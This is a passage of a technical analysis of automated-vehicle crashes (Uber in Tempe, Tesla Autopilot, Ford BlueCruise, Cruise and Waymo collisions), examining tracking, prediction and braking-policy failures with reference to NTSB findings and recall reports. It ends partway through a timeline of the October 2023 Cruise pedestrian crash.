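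Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 cases the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed specified for the system's pedestrian function. However, a track test by Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, supports them. It used the same model at the same speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially.

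Volvo's system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Uber's software, though late, might therefore have recognised it early enough for a car that was allowed to brake hard.

The other backup was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. Investigators who visited the site at night found that the street lights lit the pedestrian's path well enough, although the dashcam video makes the road look much darker.

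Uber had given the human operator, who served as the backup, little support. In autumn 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who also had to record notable events on a tablet. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the operator. People are poor at watching for rare failures in a system that usually works, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

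### How much the history rule explains

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor oversight of operators, its failure to counter their complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's failure to classify the woman and predict her path appears further down, in a finding that Uber had not managed a foreseeable risk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

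The history rule caused the predictions that the woman would stand still, because after each change of class the software had only one position for her and no velocity. The rule is harder to blame for the predictions that she would travel along the left lane. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the class remained "bicycle", which gave the software up to 1.1 seconds of usable history. She walked nearly two metres towards the car's lane in that time, yet the prediction did not change. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal of following the lane than to her recorded movement, and it was still using this prediction when braking had to start.

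A complete history would have contradicted that goal much more strongly. According to the NTSB, the woman was about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane, about 20 feet from the kerb, at 3.9 seconds. She had covered 3 metres in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.75 m/s. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so a constant-velocity prediction would have put her at the edge of the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. The software did record her partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. The two earlier positions were therefore enough to predict the conflict 1.8 seconds before the braking deadline. Real measurements are noisier than these rounded distances, but there was plenty of time to collect more.

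An earlier alarm probably required removing the rule, but that alone might not have been enough. The software would also have had to let her observed movement override the assumption that a bicycle follows its lane. Uber's description of the old software does not show how it weighted her movement against that assumption.

Another problem, as in the Urban Challenge, was that the planner took "static" to mean that an unknown object would stay where it was, when the software had no information about its speed. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a study of conflicting goals in automated vehicles, argues that the car could safely have slowed down before it had identified what was ahead, since there was no other traffic. By a rough calculation, braking gently at 2 m/s² from 3.8 seconds before impact, when the object's classification began to alternate, would have brought the car to the crossing point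 about a second later and at roughly half its speed. The woman might have been past it by then. Slowing for every doubtful label would be impractical in traffic, but this object was in the roadway and its label changed several times in about a second.

The history rule and the lane-following goals together explain most of the delay before the alarm, but not why nobody in the car intervened. The car hit the woman at 39 mph after the alarm because of Uber's braking policy. The NTSB listed the operator first among the causes, but Uber wrote the prediction rules, weakened the automatic braking and left one person to compensate for both, so the strongest criticism is of how the company managed the risk rather than of any single line of its software. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that prosecutors said in 2019 Uber was not criminally liable.

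### The fixes and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then it had changed the software in several ways:

- The predictor used all of an object's previous positions, even if its class had changed.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing the road.
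- The car no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it braked even if it could only reduce the force of a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency.

Uber reported that hard braking from false alarms had not increased since it dropped action suppression. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a car on a short, slow loop encounters fewer situations that could trigger a false alarm than one on a 45 mph road.

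The NTSB asked Uber to assess these changes, so Uber replayed the crash with its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it started to brake more than four seconds before impact, roughly twice as early as the old limits required.

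So much of the software had changed that the replay cannot show the effect of the history rule alone, and it may hardly have tested that rule. If the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 4.5 seconds and kept that label, even the old rule would not have discarded her history after that point. The early braking could then have come mainly from better classification and the new crossing goal.

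A more informative test would change one component at a time. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai et al., 2024) proposes a tool that does this in simulation. The simulator has the true position and movement of every object, so the tool can replace the output of one component, such as perception or prediction, with a correct version and rerun the scene. If the collision no longer happens, that component's error was necessary for it. The tool identified the faulty component every time on a set of real bugs from open-source driving software.

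Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to explain why such a tool is needed. The log shows that the system detected the pedestrian, but it cannot show whether the predictor was itself faulty or was misled by the changing classes, or whether the planner was unprepared for someone crossing there. Replacing whole components would probably implicate more than one of them, because either a steady "pedestrian" label or a correct prediction could have led the car to brake in time. Isolating the effect of the history rule would require rerunning the March 2018 software with the history kept and the classifier, goals and braking limits unchanged.

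## Tesla Autopilot at Delray Beach, 2019: a crossing truck that was not tracked consistently

In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot drove into the side of a truck in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told investigators that its software had not tracked the truck consistently. In the Tempe crash a year earlier, Uber's software had tracked the pedestrian until the car hit her, but it repeatedly ignored her previous positions. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the Tesla's driver was supposed to watch the road. The official findings mostly concern the driver's inattention and Tesla's decision to let people use Autopilot on that kind of road.

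### The crash and Tesla's account of it

At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was driving south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph (31 m/s). A truck pulling a semitrailer came out of a farm driveway on the right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and began to cross the highway at about 11 mph (5 m/s). The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the driver, and the car coasted another 1,680 feet, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

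Neither the driver nor Autopilot braked or steered away. Citing the NTSB's brief, Associated Press' *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* reports that the driver switched on adaptive cruise control 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no pressure on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. Tesla told the NTSB that this was too short to trigger a warning.

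In its brief, as quoted by the Associated Press, the NTSB wrote that, according to Tesla, Autopilot's camera software "did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat". The NTSB did not present this as its own finding. "Consistently" implies that the software detected the truck at least some of the time. The detector may have missed the truck in many frames, or the tracker may have repeatedly lost it and started again. The words "or threat" also allow the possibility that the software tracked the truck but did not judge it to be dangerous.

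David Friedman of Consumer Reports, a US product-testing organisation, argued in *As NTSB Again Links Death to Autopilot, Tesla Must Act Now* that Autopilot either could not see the side of a large truck or could not react to it safely. Tesla's answers to the NTSB suggest both. Besides the inconsistent tracking, the company said that the car's forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed, so even perfect tracking might not have triggered either system.

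### How much time a steady track would have given

A rough reconstruction shows what better tracking could have achieved. It assumes that the truck crossed at a right angle and a steady 11 mph, and that the car hit it 13.8 metres behind its front, as in a very similar crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The last column gives how fast the front of the truck was moving towards or away from the car, after subtracting the car's own motion.

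| Seconds before impact | Car's distance from the truck's path | Front of the truck | Speed towards or away from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 154 m | 11 m short of the car's path | 0.3 m/s |
| 4 | 123 m | 6 m short | 0.2 m/s |
| 3 | 93 m | 1 m short | Less than 0.1 m/s |
| 2 | 62 m | 4 m past | 0.3 m/s |

At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the car needed 68 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. The truck had been across its path for only about 0.6 seconds by then, so a system that waited until the truck was directly ahead would have had that long to detect it, confirm the track and start braking hard.

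Gentler braking would have worked if it had started earlier, because the truck was moving out of the way. Slowing at 2.5 m/s² from five seconds before impact would have delayed the car's arrival by two seconds, just enough for a truck as long as the one in Williston to clear the lane. But at that point the front of the truck was still 11 metres from the car's path, and most trucks that roll slowly up to a stop sign stop. To brake that early, Autopilot would have had to track the truck steadily and predict that it would keep going.

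### Why the side of a trailer is hard to detect

The NTSB did not establish why the vision system had trouble with the truck. Engineers can infer several possible reasons from how the sensors work.

Autosteer used a camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors, according to the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*. Radar measures speed from the change in frequency of the returning signal, which reveals only motion towards or away from the sensor. If an object crosses at speed u, and the part that reflects the signal is a distance r away and a distance y to the side of the car's path, the radar measures

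u · y / r

once the software has subtracted the car's own motion. Four seconds before impact this was 4.9 × 6 ÷ 123, or about 0.2 m/s, for a truck moving at 4.9 m/s. For the part of the trailer straight ahead, y is zero, so the measured speed is zero too. An overhead sign or a bridge gives the same reading. Software that discards apparently stationary returns, to avoid braking for signs and bridges, could therefore discard the trailer as well.

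The software could instead measure how the truck's position shifts sideways over time. This is difficult with a long, plain trailer because its side looks much the same along its length. The part straight ahead barely changes as the trailer crosses, and the motion is detectable only at its front and rear edges. A camera has the same problem, and a plain surface also gives a detector few features to recognise.

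The space under the trailer adds to the difficulty. At Williston, the trailer's lower edge was high enough for the car's bonnet to pass beneath it. A radar mounted low on a car may send much of its signal through the gap, and a camera can capture the road on the far side. A detector might also report the cab and the rear wheels as separate vehicles with open road between them.

### The earlier crash at Williston

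On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot was driving east near Williston at 74 mph when a truck turned left across its lanes. The car went under the trailer and the driver died. It was a clear afternoon with the sun behind the car, and the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a more complete failure of perception than the one Tesla reported at Delray Beach. In that earlier crash, investigators found no record that the car had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected vehicles ahead seven times during the trip, but none in the last 95 seconds. The agency concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The recovered data covered 53 variables but included no camera images of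 the crash, so they cannot show whether a sensor picked up a weak signal from the truck that the software discarded.

One documented rule could have contributed. If the Model S's camera detected an object in the car's path but could not classify it as a vehicle, emergency braking required the radar to detect it too. This reduces false alarms, but a miss by either sensor prevents braking. The NTSB did not find that the rule decided the outcome at Williston.

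The weakness was common in the industry. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency braking systems, and none had designed those in models up to 2016 to brake for crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Model S nor a Mercedes C300 responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path, though the Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. Because a system can work as designed and still fail to detect a truck crossing the road, the lack of an identified defect is a poor guide to how well the system perceives.

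The newer car at Delray Beach seems to have detected the crossing truck some of the time. Better hardware and software may be the reason, but two crashes with different kinds of evidence are not enough to establish this.

### Inattention and the wrong kind of road

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Delray Beach crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed three contributing factors: Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage from driving; Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for; and NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers set such limits. The NTSB did not mention detection or tracking in its probable cause statement.

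The highway had about 34 junctions and private driveways in five miles, according to Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020). At 69 mph, the car would have passed one roughly every eight seconds. Tesla warned in its manuals that Autopilot was for limited-access highways without cross traffic, and it maintained that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times.

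After Williston, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers enforce such limits in software, because cars could already identify the type of road from maps and GPS. At Williston, the software had treated a highway with junctions as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed Autopilot to run at up to 90 mph. The Associated Press reported in 2020 that board members were frustrated with Tesla for ignoring the agency's earlier recommendations.

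Tesla is right that the driver must supervise Autopilot, but this requirement is a limited safeguard because drivers can be inattentive, as the operator in Tempe was. At Williston, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes Autopilot was active. At Delray Beach, the hands-off period was under eight seconds, which is little evidence of where the driver was looking. His failure to react as the truck crossed is better evidence of inattention.

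Restricting where Autopilot can operate would have prevented its use on both roads without any improvement in perception. This makes it a sensible priority for regulators, but it doesn't help on motorways, where a vehicle may be stopped in the lane.

### When the car ahead moves away

The NTSB also investigated two crashes in California in 2018 in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary objects. In Culver City in January, a Model S was following another vehicle, which changed lanes to avoid a parked fire engine. The Tesla sped up toward its set cruising speed and hit the fire engine at about 31 mph. Nobody was hurt. In Mountain View in March, a Model X steered out from behind the car it was following and into the paved wedge between two diverging lanes. It then accelerated and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver.

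Cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Once that vehicle is gone, the software treats the lane as clear until it chooses a new target. An obstacle that has just come into view has no tracking history, and if it is stationary, the software has never detected it moving. In Mountain View the car also steered out of its lane, so the crash involved more than a failure to detect what was ahead.

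### Ford's filter for stationary vehicles

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes such a filter in BlueCruise, a Ford driver-assistance system involved in two crashes in 2024. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never interpreted as moving. Ford told investigators that signs, overpasses and bridge supports could look like stationary vehicles, and that braking suddenly for them would endanger surrounding traffic.

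The rule resembles the flag that some Urban Challenge teams used to mark a stopped object as a vehicle if it had ever moved. It depends on the object's tracking history. If a car stops while the sensors are following it, the software has a record of its movement. But if the tracker loses that car and later starts a new track, the car could count as never having moved, unless the software links the two tracks.

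Emergency braking is a separate function that covers stationary vehicles when the car is traveling at high speed, but it requires the camera and radar together to reach the highest of six confidence levels. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The road was lit and straight, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver had mostly been looking at the navigation screen. The module that should have stored what the sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power, so nobody can tell whether the software was tracking the Honda.

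Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing two people. The driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. This time the module stored two seconds of data about the vehicle that the software classified as ahead in the Ford's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle reported ahead | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving | 71 m ahead, about 5 m to the right |
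| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | |
| 0.4 | Stationary | 15 m ahead |
| 0.2 | Stationary | 8 m ahead |

The NTSB concluded that the moving vehicle was probably another Hyundai, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. For at least a second after that Hyundai left the lane, the software reported nothing ahead, with confidence at zero throughout, although the stationary car was less than 60 metres away. The module stores only the vehicle that the software selects as the one ahead, so the sensors may not have detected the car, or the software may have had some record of it but not selected it.

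By the time the stationary car appeared in the data, it was too late to avoid it. Braking at 7 m/s² for the remaining 0.4 seconds would have reduced the speed by only about 6 mph. At the posted limit of 45 mph, Ford's 65 mph rule would not have applied, so the cruise control could have braked if the sensors had identified the car as a hazard.

### What regulators concluded in 2026

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the main cause of both Ford crashes. For San Antonio, it listed the inability of Ford's system "to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle ahead" as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, it listed excessive speed and Ford's failure to make its speed-limiting function work properly with BlueCruise. It did not list detection for Philadelphia, even though that is the crash with sensor data, and it did not list tracking for either crash. A Ford spokesperson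 told CNN, in a story carried by KVIA, that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. That is compatible with the NTSB's findings, since the cruise control worked as designed when it did not brake.

NHTSA has issued a safety standard for emergency braking. According to the NTSB, the standard's tests cover stationary vehicles, highway speeds and darkness. NHTSA also investigated crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's newer driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, and noted in its closing summary that the system relies only on cameras. A radar filter therefore cannot explain the system's failures, but camera software can also miss an object or lose track of it.

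The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require cars with such systems to record whether the automation was available and engaged, what alerts it gave and what faults occurred. These data would show whether the driver or the automation was controlling the car. Investigators would also need the software's list of tracked objects, including those it ignored, to tell whether it never detected an object, lost track of it or filtered it out by design.

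## An articulated bus and a towed pickup truck, 2023: connected bodies whose motion was mispredicted

A lorry with a semitrailer, like the one in the Delray Beach crash, is two bodies joined by a hinge. An articulated bus has the same structure, and a tow truck forms a similar pair with the vehicle it pulls. In three collisions in 2023, driverless cars from the American robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo hit the rear part of such a pair after mispredicting how it would move. Nobody was hurt. Cruise's recall report explains the mistake in some detail, but Waymo's gives less, so more of the cause has to be inferred.

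### The bus in San Francisco

On 23 March 2023, an articulated city bus pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a driverless Cruise car. The bus moved into the car's lane and then slowed down. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph. In Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, chief executive Kyle Vogt described the bus's behaviour as "reasonable and predictable" and the damage to the car as minor. Claims Journal (2023) called the damage moderate.

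Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) covers 300 vehicles and gives three conditions for the error:

1. The ADS first detected both the front and the rear section of the bus.
2. The bus then moved so that its rear section completely hid the front one.
3. The bus slowed down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view.

The software had recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the rear section would follow the front section's path. Once the front section was hidden, the software kept predicting that the front was moving forward and the rear would follow, even though the rear section was in full view throughout and was slowing down.

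The sensors could still measure the rear section of the bus while the front was hidden. When a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the sensors have nothing to measure, so it is reasonable for a tracker to keep predicting the pedestrian's motion. But two bus sections joined by a hinge cannot travel at very different speeds for long, so the slowing rear was good evidence that the hidden front was slowing too.

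Philip Koopman, an engineering professor who studies automated vehicle safety, cited the crash as an example in testimony to the US Congress. Koopman (2023) recalled that people used to say a car with so many different sensors would never run into a bus. More sensors would not have helped here, because the software gave too little weight to what the existing ones could measure.

### How quickly the gap closes

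Cruise did not publish the speeds or distances before the crash, but an invented example shows how little time such an error leaves. Suppose the car and the bus are both travelling at 7 m/s (16 mph), 10 metres apart, when the bus starts to brake at 2 m/s². The software predicts that the bus will keep its speed, so the car stays at 7 m/s. After t seconds the gap has shrunk by ½ · 2 · t², or t² metres.

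| Seconds after the bus starts braking | Predicted gap | Actual gap | Actual speed of the bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m | 10 m | 7 m/s |
| 1 | 10 m | 9 m | 5 m/s |
| 2 | 10 m | 6 m | 3 m/s |
| 3 | 10 m | 1 m | 1 m/s |

The gap shrinks by one metre in the first second and by five in the third. A car that can brake at 7 m/s² has to start braking within about 2.7 seconds to stop short of the bus. If it starts braking at 2.9 seconds, it hits the bus at about 11 mph.

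A much simpler tracker, which treated the rear section as an independent vehicle and assumed constant speed, would have handled this example because it would have measured that speed again in every cycle. After two seconds, it would have found the bus 6 metres ahead and the gap closing at 4 m/s, which leaves 1.5 seconds to a collision and is a clear reason to brake. Modelling the bend between the sections is useful in a turn, when the front section shows where the rear is about to go, but it made the prediction worse in this crash.

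### What a link between two sections should do

A link can carry information in both directions. Suppose the front section was moving at 7 m/s when it disappeared. Two seconds later its speed is uncertain by perhaps 3 m/s, because the bus driver may have braked or accelerated. The sensors measure the rear section at 3 m/s, give or take 0.3 m/s. If both sections must share one speed, the best estimate weights each figure by the inverse square of its uncertainty:

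(7/3² + 3/0.3²) ÷ (1/3² + 1/0.3²) = 3.04 m/s

The old estimate for the hidden section hardly affects the result. The Kalman filter's gain follows the same principle.

Cruise's software reached the opposite result, and there are at least two possible explanations. The link may have worked only from front to rear, or it may have worked in both directions but with far too much confidence in the hidden section. Cruise's description fits either explanation, and the company did not say what it changed in the update.

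### The pickup truck in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane. It was pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and both impacts were at low relative speed.

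Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles. It attributes the pickup's odd position to its rearmost axle, which had "a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was facing backwards, so this axle carried its front wheels, which were turned to one side.

The turned wheels matter because an ordinary trailer straightens out. If a tow truck drives in a straight line, the angle θ between it and a trailer with unsteered wheels shrinks roughly as

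θ = θ₀ · exp(−s/L)

where θ₀ is the starting angle, s is the distance driven and L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. With L at 3.5 metres, a trailer that starts at 20° is within 3° of straight after 7 metres. If its wheels are turned by 20°, however, it settles where the wheels point in the direction of travel, which means that the body stays at 20° for as long as the tow truck drives straight. Its axle then runs 3.5 × sin 20° = 1.2 metres to one side of the tow truck's path.

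In Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles for the wrong prediction. It does not say what the software predicted instead. Two candidates fit the description:

- The software may have expected the pickup to swing into line behind the tow truck, as a trailer would. At 10 m/s that takes less than a second.
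- It may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction its body was pointing, as an independent vehicle would. At 10 m/s and 20°, that means moving sideways at 3.4 m/s towards the turning lane.

Either way, the pickup would soon have left the Waymo car's lane. The recall report stresses that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind" the tow truck, which makes the trailer explanation somewhat more likely. A backward-facing vehicle could also look like oncoming traffic, but a car that predicted oncoming traffic would normally brake.

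Under both explanations, the pickup's past positions would have been enough to predict its motion correctly, since it was moving straight ahead and staying the same distance from the tow truck's path. An assumption about how towed or independent vehicles move may have outweighed that evidence, much as the lane-following assumption seems to have done in Tempe.

The trailer assumption is a natural one, and it also appears in work on a related problem. *Hybrid Machine Learning for Articulation Angle Estimation of Truck-Semitrailer Combinations* (2026) covers how a truck can estimate the angle of its own trailer without a dedicated sensor. According to the paper, methods based purely on the geometry of motion often start by setting the angle to zero while the truck drives straight. That would have been wrong for the Phoenix pickup, which kept a large angle in straight driving.

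### One object, two objects or two linked objects

Both recall reports describe prediction errors, and neither reports a segmentation error. Both also leave the form's "Description of the Cause" field unreported, although Cruise blames prediction in its chronology. It is therefore an inference that the software's representation of these vehicles contributed to the collisions. The inference is fairly safe for Cruise, which said its software predicted the bus as connected sections. It is weaker for Waymo, which did not say whether its software treated the tow truck and the pickup as linked.

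Designers have three basic options, and each would have handled the two situations differently.

| Representation | Bus with a hidden front section | Pickup at a fixed angle |
|---|---|---|
| One rigid object | Speed comes from the visible rear, so braking is detected | The shape stays fixed, so the prediction is right while the tow truck drives straight |
| Two separate objects | The rear has its own measured speed, so braking is detected | Wrong if the software expects the pickup to go where its body points |
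| Two linked objects | Right only if the visible rear can correct the estimate for the front | Right only if the model allows a steady angle |

Treating the connected bodies as a single rigid object works surprisingly well here, but only because neither case depends on predicting a bend. It fails badly in a turn. If a bus with two 9-metre sections bends by 40°, a rectangular box aligned with the rear section has to be about 8 metres wide to contain the front section too. That is wider than two traffic lanes, and much of the box is empty road.

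Research datasets disagree on whether to label connected bodies as one object or two, which matters because detectors learn from these labels. *The Interstate-24 3D Dataset* (2023), recorded by cameras along a motorway, draws one box around a towing vehicle and its trailer because they behave as "a single semi-rigid body". Argoverse's *3D Object Detection*, the guide to a widely used benchmark, puts the cab of an articulated lorry and its trailer in separate categories but gives an articulated bus a single category. The benchmark also counts duplicate detections of one object as false positives, so a detector that reports two boxes could be right about a lorry but be penalised for a bus that bends in much the same way.

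Newer datasets record more of the structure. *DrivIng* (2026) marks each bus and truck as "bendy" or "rigid" and gives trailers their own class. *CATS-V2V* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) records the connection itself with a "virtual link" label, which marks two objects as physically coupled, such as a pickup and the trailer behind it. A detector trained on such labels could learn to report the connection, but the labels do not describe how the linked parts move.

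Training labels can also omit hidden sections of a vehicle. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of the nuScenes driving dataset discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points, because the object was probably hidden or far away. This rule would remove a separately labelled front section of a bus whenever the rear section hid it completely. A network trained on these labels would get no examples of where the front section was while hidden, the situation in which Cruise's software failed.

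### Models of linked vehicles

Companies had worked on explicit models of linked vehicles before the 2023 collisions. *Modeling articulated objects* (Bosse, Dobrev and Sheng, 2021), a patent granted to Zoox, and a later patent, *Tracking articulated objects* (Das, Dobrev and colleagues, 2022), represent an articulated vehicle as two segments that rotate relative to each other about a pivot. The software then has to estimate the angle at the pivot as well as the vehicle's position and speed.

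*Tracking Different Sections of Articulated Vehicles* (2022), a patent application for a radar system, takes a looser approach, giving each identifiable section its own box and monitoring each box's velocity separately. This would have suited the San Francisco bus, whose visible section was the one the car needed to track. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, applied for its own patent two months after the bus collision. *Tracking of Articulated Vehicles* (Djuric and Xu, 2024) also divides the vehicle into a first and a second portion. Patents show which ideas engineers considered worth protecting, but they don't show whether a company uses those ideas in its vehicles or how well they work.

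Research on tracking other articulated vehicles is scarce. Much of the recent work concerns a driverless truck's own trailer, which can block its sensors. *TruckV2X* (2025) puts the loss of visibility at more than 70% in a 90° turn. In *Mind the Hitch*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) place cameras on both the cab and the trailer in a simulator and train a network to estimate continuously where the trailer is relative to the cab. Assuming a fixed position for the trailer produced large errors. The version that also used earlier frames had the smallest position error, about 0.45 metres, and they credit those frames with keeping the estimate steady when the trailer turns quickly or is briefly hidden.

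A car behind someone else's bus has a harder task because it has no cameras on the bus and has to infer where the hinge is. It also can't determine in advance that a towed vehicle's wheels are turned. A practical model would therefore have to estimate how the rear part actually follows the front, and widen its range of predictions when the two don't move as expected.

### From collision to recall

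| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023, twice |
| Company informs NHTSA | 24 March | 15 December |
| Software update | 25 March | 20 December to 12 January |
| Decision to file a recall | 29 March | 7 February 2024 |
| Date on the recall report | 3 April | 16 February 2024 |

Cruise had a team working on the problem within an hour, according to Vogt, and updated every car within two days. Waymo told the Phoenix police and the state's public safety department about the collisions on the same day, but took nine days to begin its update and more than three weeks to complete it. Some of its cars may therefore have run the old software for a month after the collisions. Waymo considered the risk low because such a combination of vehicles is very rare and both impacts were minor. A slower release also leaves more time to find new faults in an update, such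 as the one behind the Cruise crash, which a software release had introduced ten weeks earlier, on 12 January 2023.

That date also weakens one of Cruise's arguments. Vogt wrote that the company's cars had driven over a million miles without a human driver and had no other collision of this kind, but only the miles driven since 12 January tested the faulty software. Even a million miles with that software would have left the collision rate very uncertain, because a single collision is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere between about 0.03 and 5.6. Vogt also cited extensive simulations in which similar collisions were extremely unlikely, even under very similar conditions. The simulations are better evidence that such collisions are rare, but he gave no figures for them.

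Each company had updated all the affected cars before it filed its recall, and it had no outside owners to notify, so the main benefit of filing was a public record. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), attached to its filing, says the company reported the fault voluntarily and for transparency. Waymo also calls its recall voluntary, but it filed only after five discussions with NHTSA and says it considered points the agency raised. Without these filings, outsiders would probably know only that a car had hit a bus and that two others had hit a pickup.

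### The same mistake minutes apart

When cars run identical software, a misprediction of the pickup's motion by one car will probably be repeated by the next one that approaches from a similar position. Two human drivers make largely separate judgements, so if each had a 1% chance of misjudging the pickup, the chance that both would do so would be about 1 in 10,000.

The expected number of collisions is the number of encounters multiplied by the chance of a collision in each. Waymo's argument that the situation was rare applies only to the number of encounters. The second collision suggests that the chance of a collision per encounter was high, though Waymo did not report whether its other cars had passed the same pickup safely. A larger fleet will meet more rare situations, so a fault of this kind matters more as a company grows, even if the software gets no worse.

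Waymo's fault in Phoenix was more likely to recur than Cruise's. Cruise's fault depended on the positions of the vehicles and when the bus braked, so another Cruise car behind the same bus might well have stopped in time. In Phoenix, the dangerous arrangement lasted as long as the tow truck kept driving, and every Waymo car that came up behind it faced nearly the same problem.

No software update could have arrived in the few minutes between the Phoenix collisions. As a quicker safeguard, a car that has hit something could alert the rest of the fleet, so that other cars slow down or avoid the street until staff have looked at the data. Waymo's accounts mention no such warning. Sending one would have required knowing only where the collision had happened and that the tow truck was still moving, without first understanding the prediction error.

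Vogt presented fleet-wide updates as one of the great benefits of automated vehicles because every car improves at once, but that depends on the update working. In December 2025, Waymo informed NHTSA of a recall of 3,067 vehicles, nearly seven times as many as in the towing case, after its cars had repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. The NTSB is investigating school bus incidents in Austin, Texas, including two in January 2026, a month after Waymo reported the recall.

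## Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023: a pedestrian lost from tracking around the moment of impact

Six months after its collision with the bus, Cruise had a far more serious crash. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing near Market Street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise's software had tracked her for 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, but it lost track of her within a second of that impact.

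Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with a California regulator, after redacting much of Exponent's technical detail. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into one timeline and judged the car's design more harshly than Exponent had.

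| Seconds from contact | Pedestrian | Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Steps onto the crossing against the signal | Accelerating from a green light, at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | Leaves the Cruise car's lane | About 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | Stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic | Still accelerating |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Carried by the Nissan | Drops her track, then detects her only intermittently |
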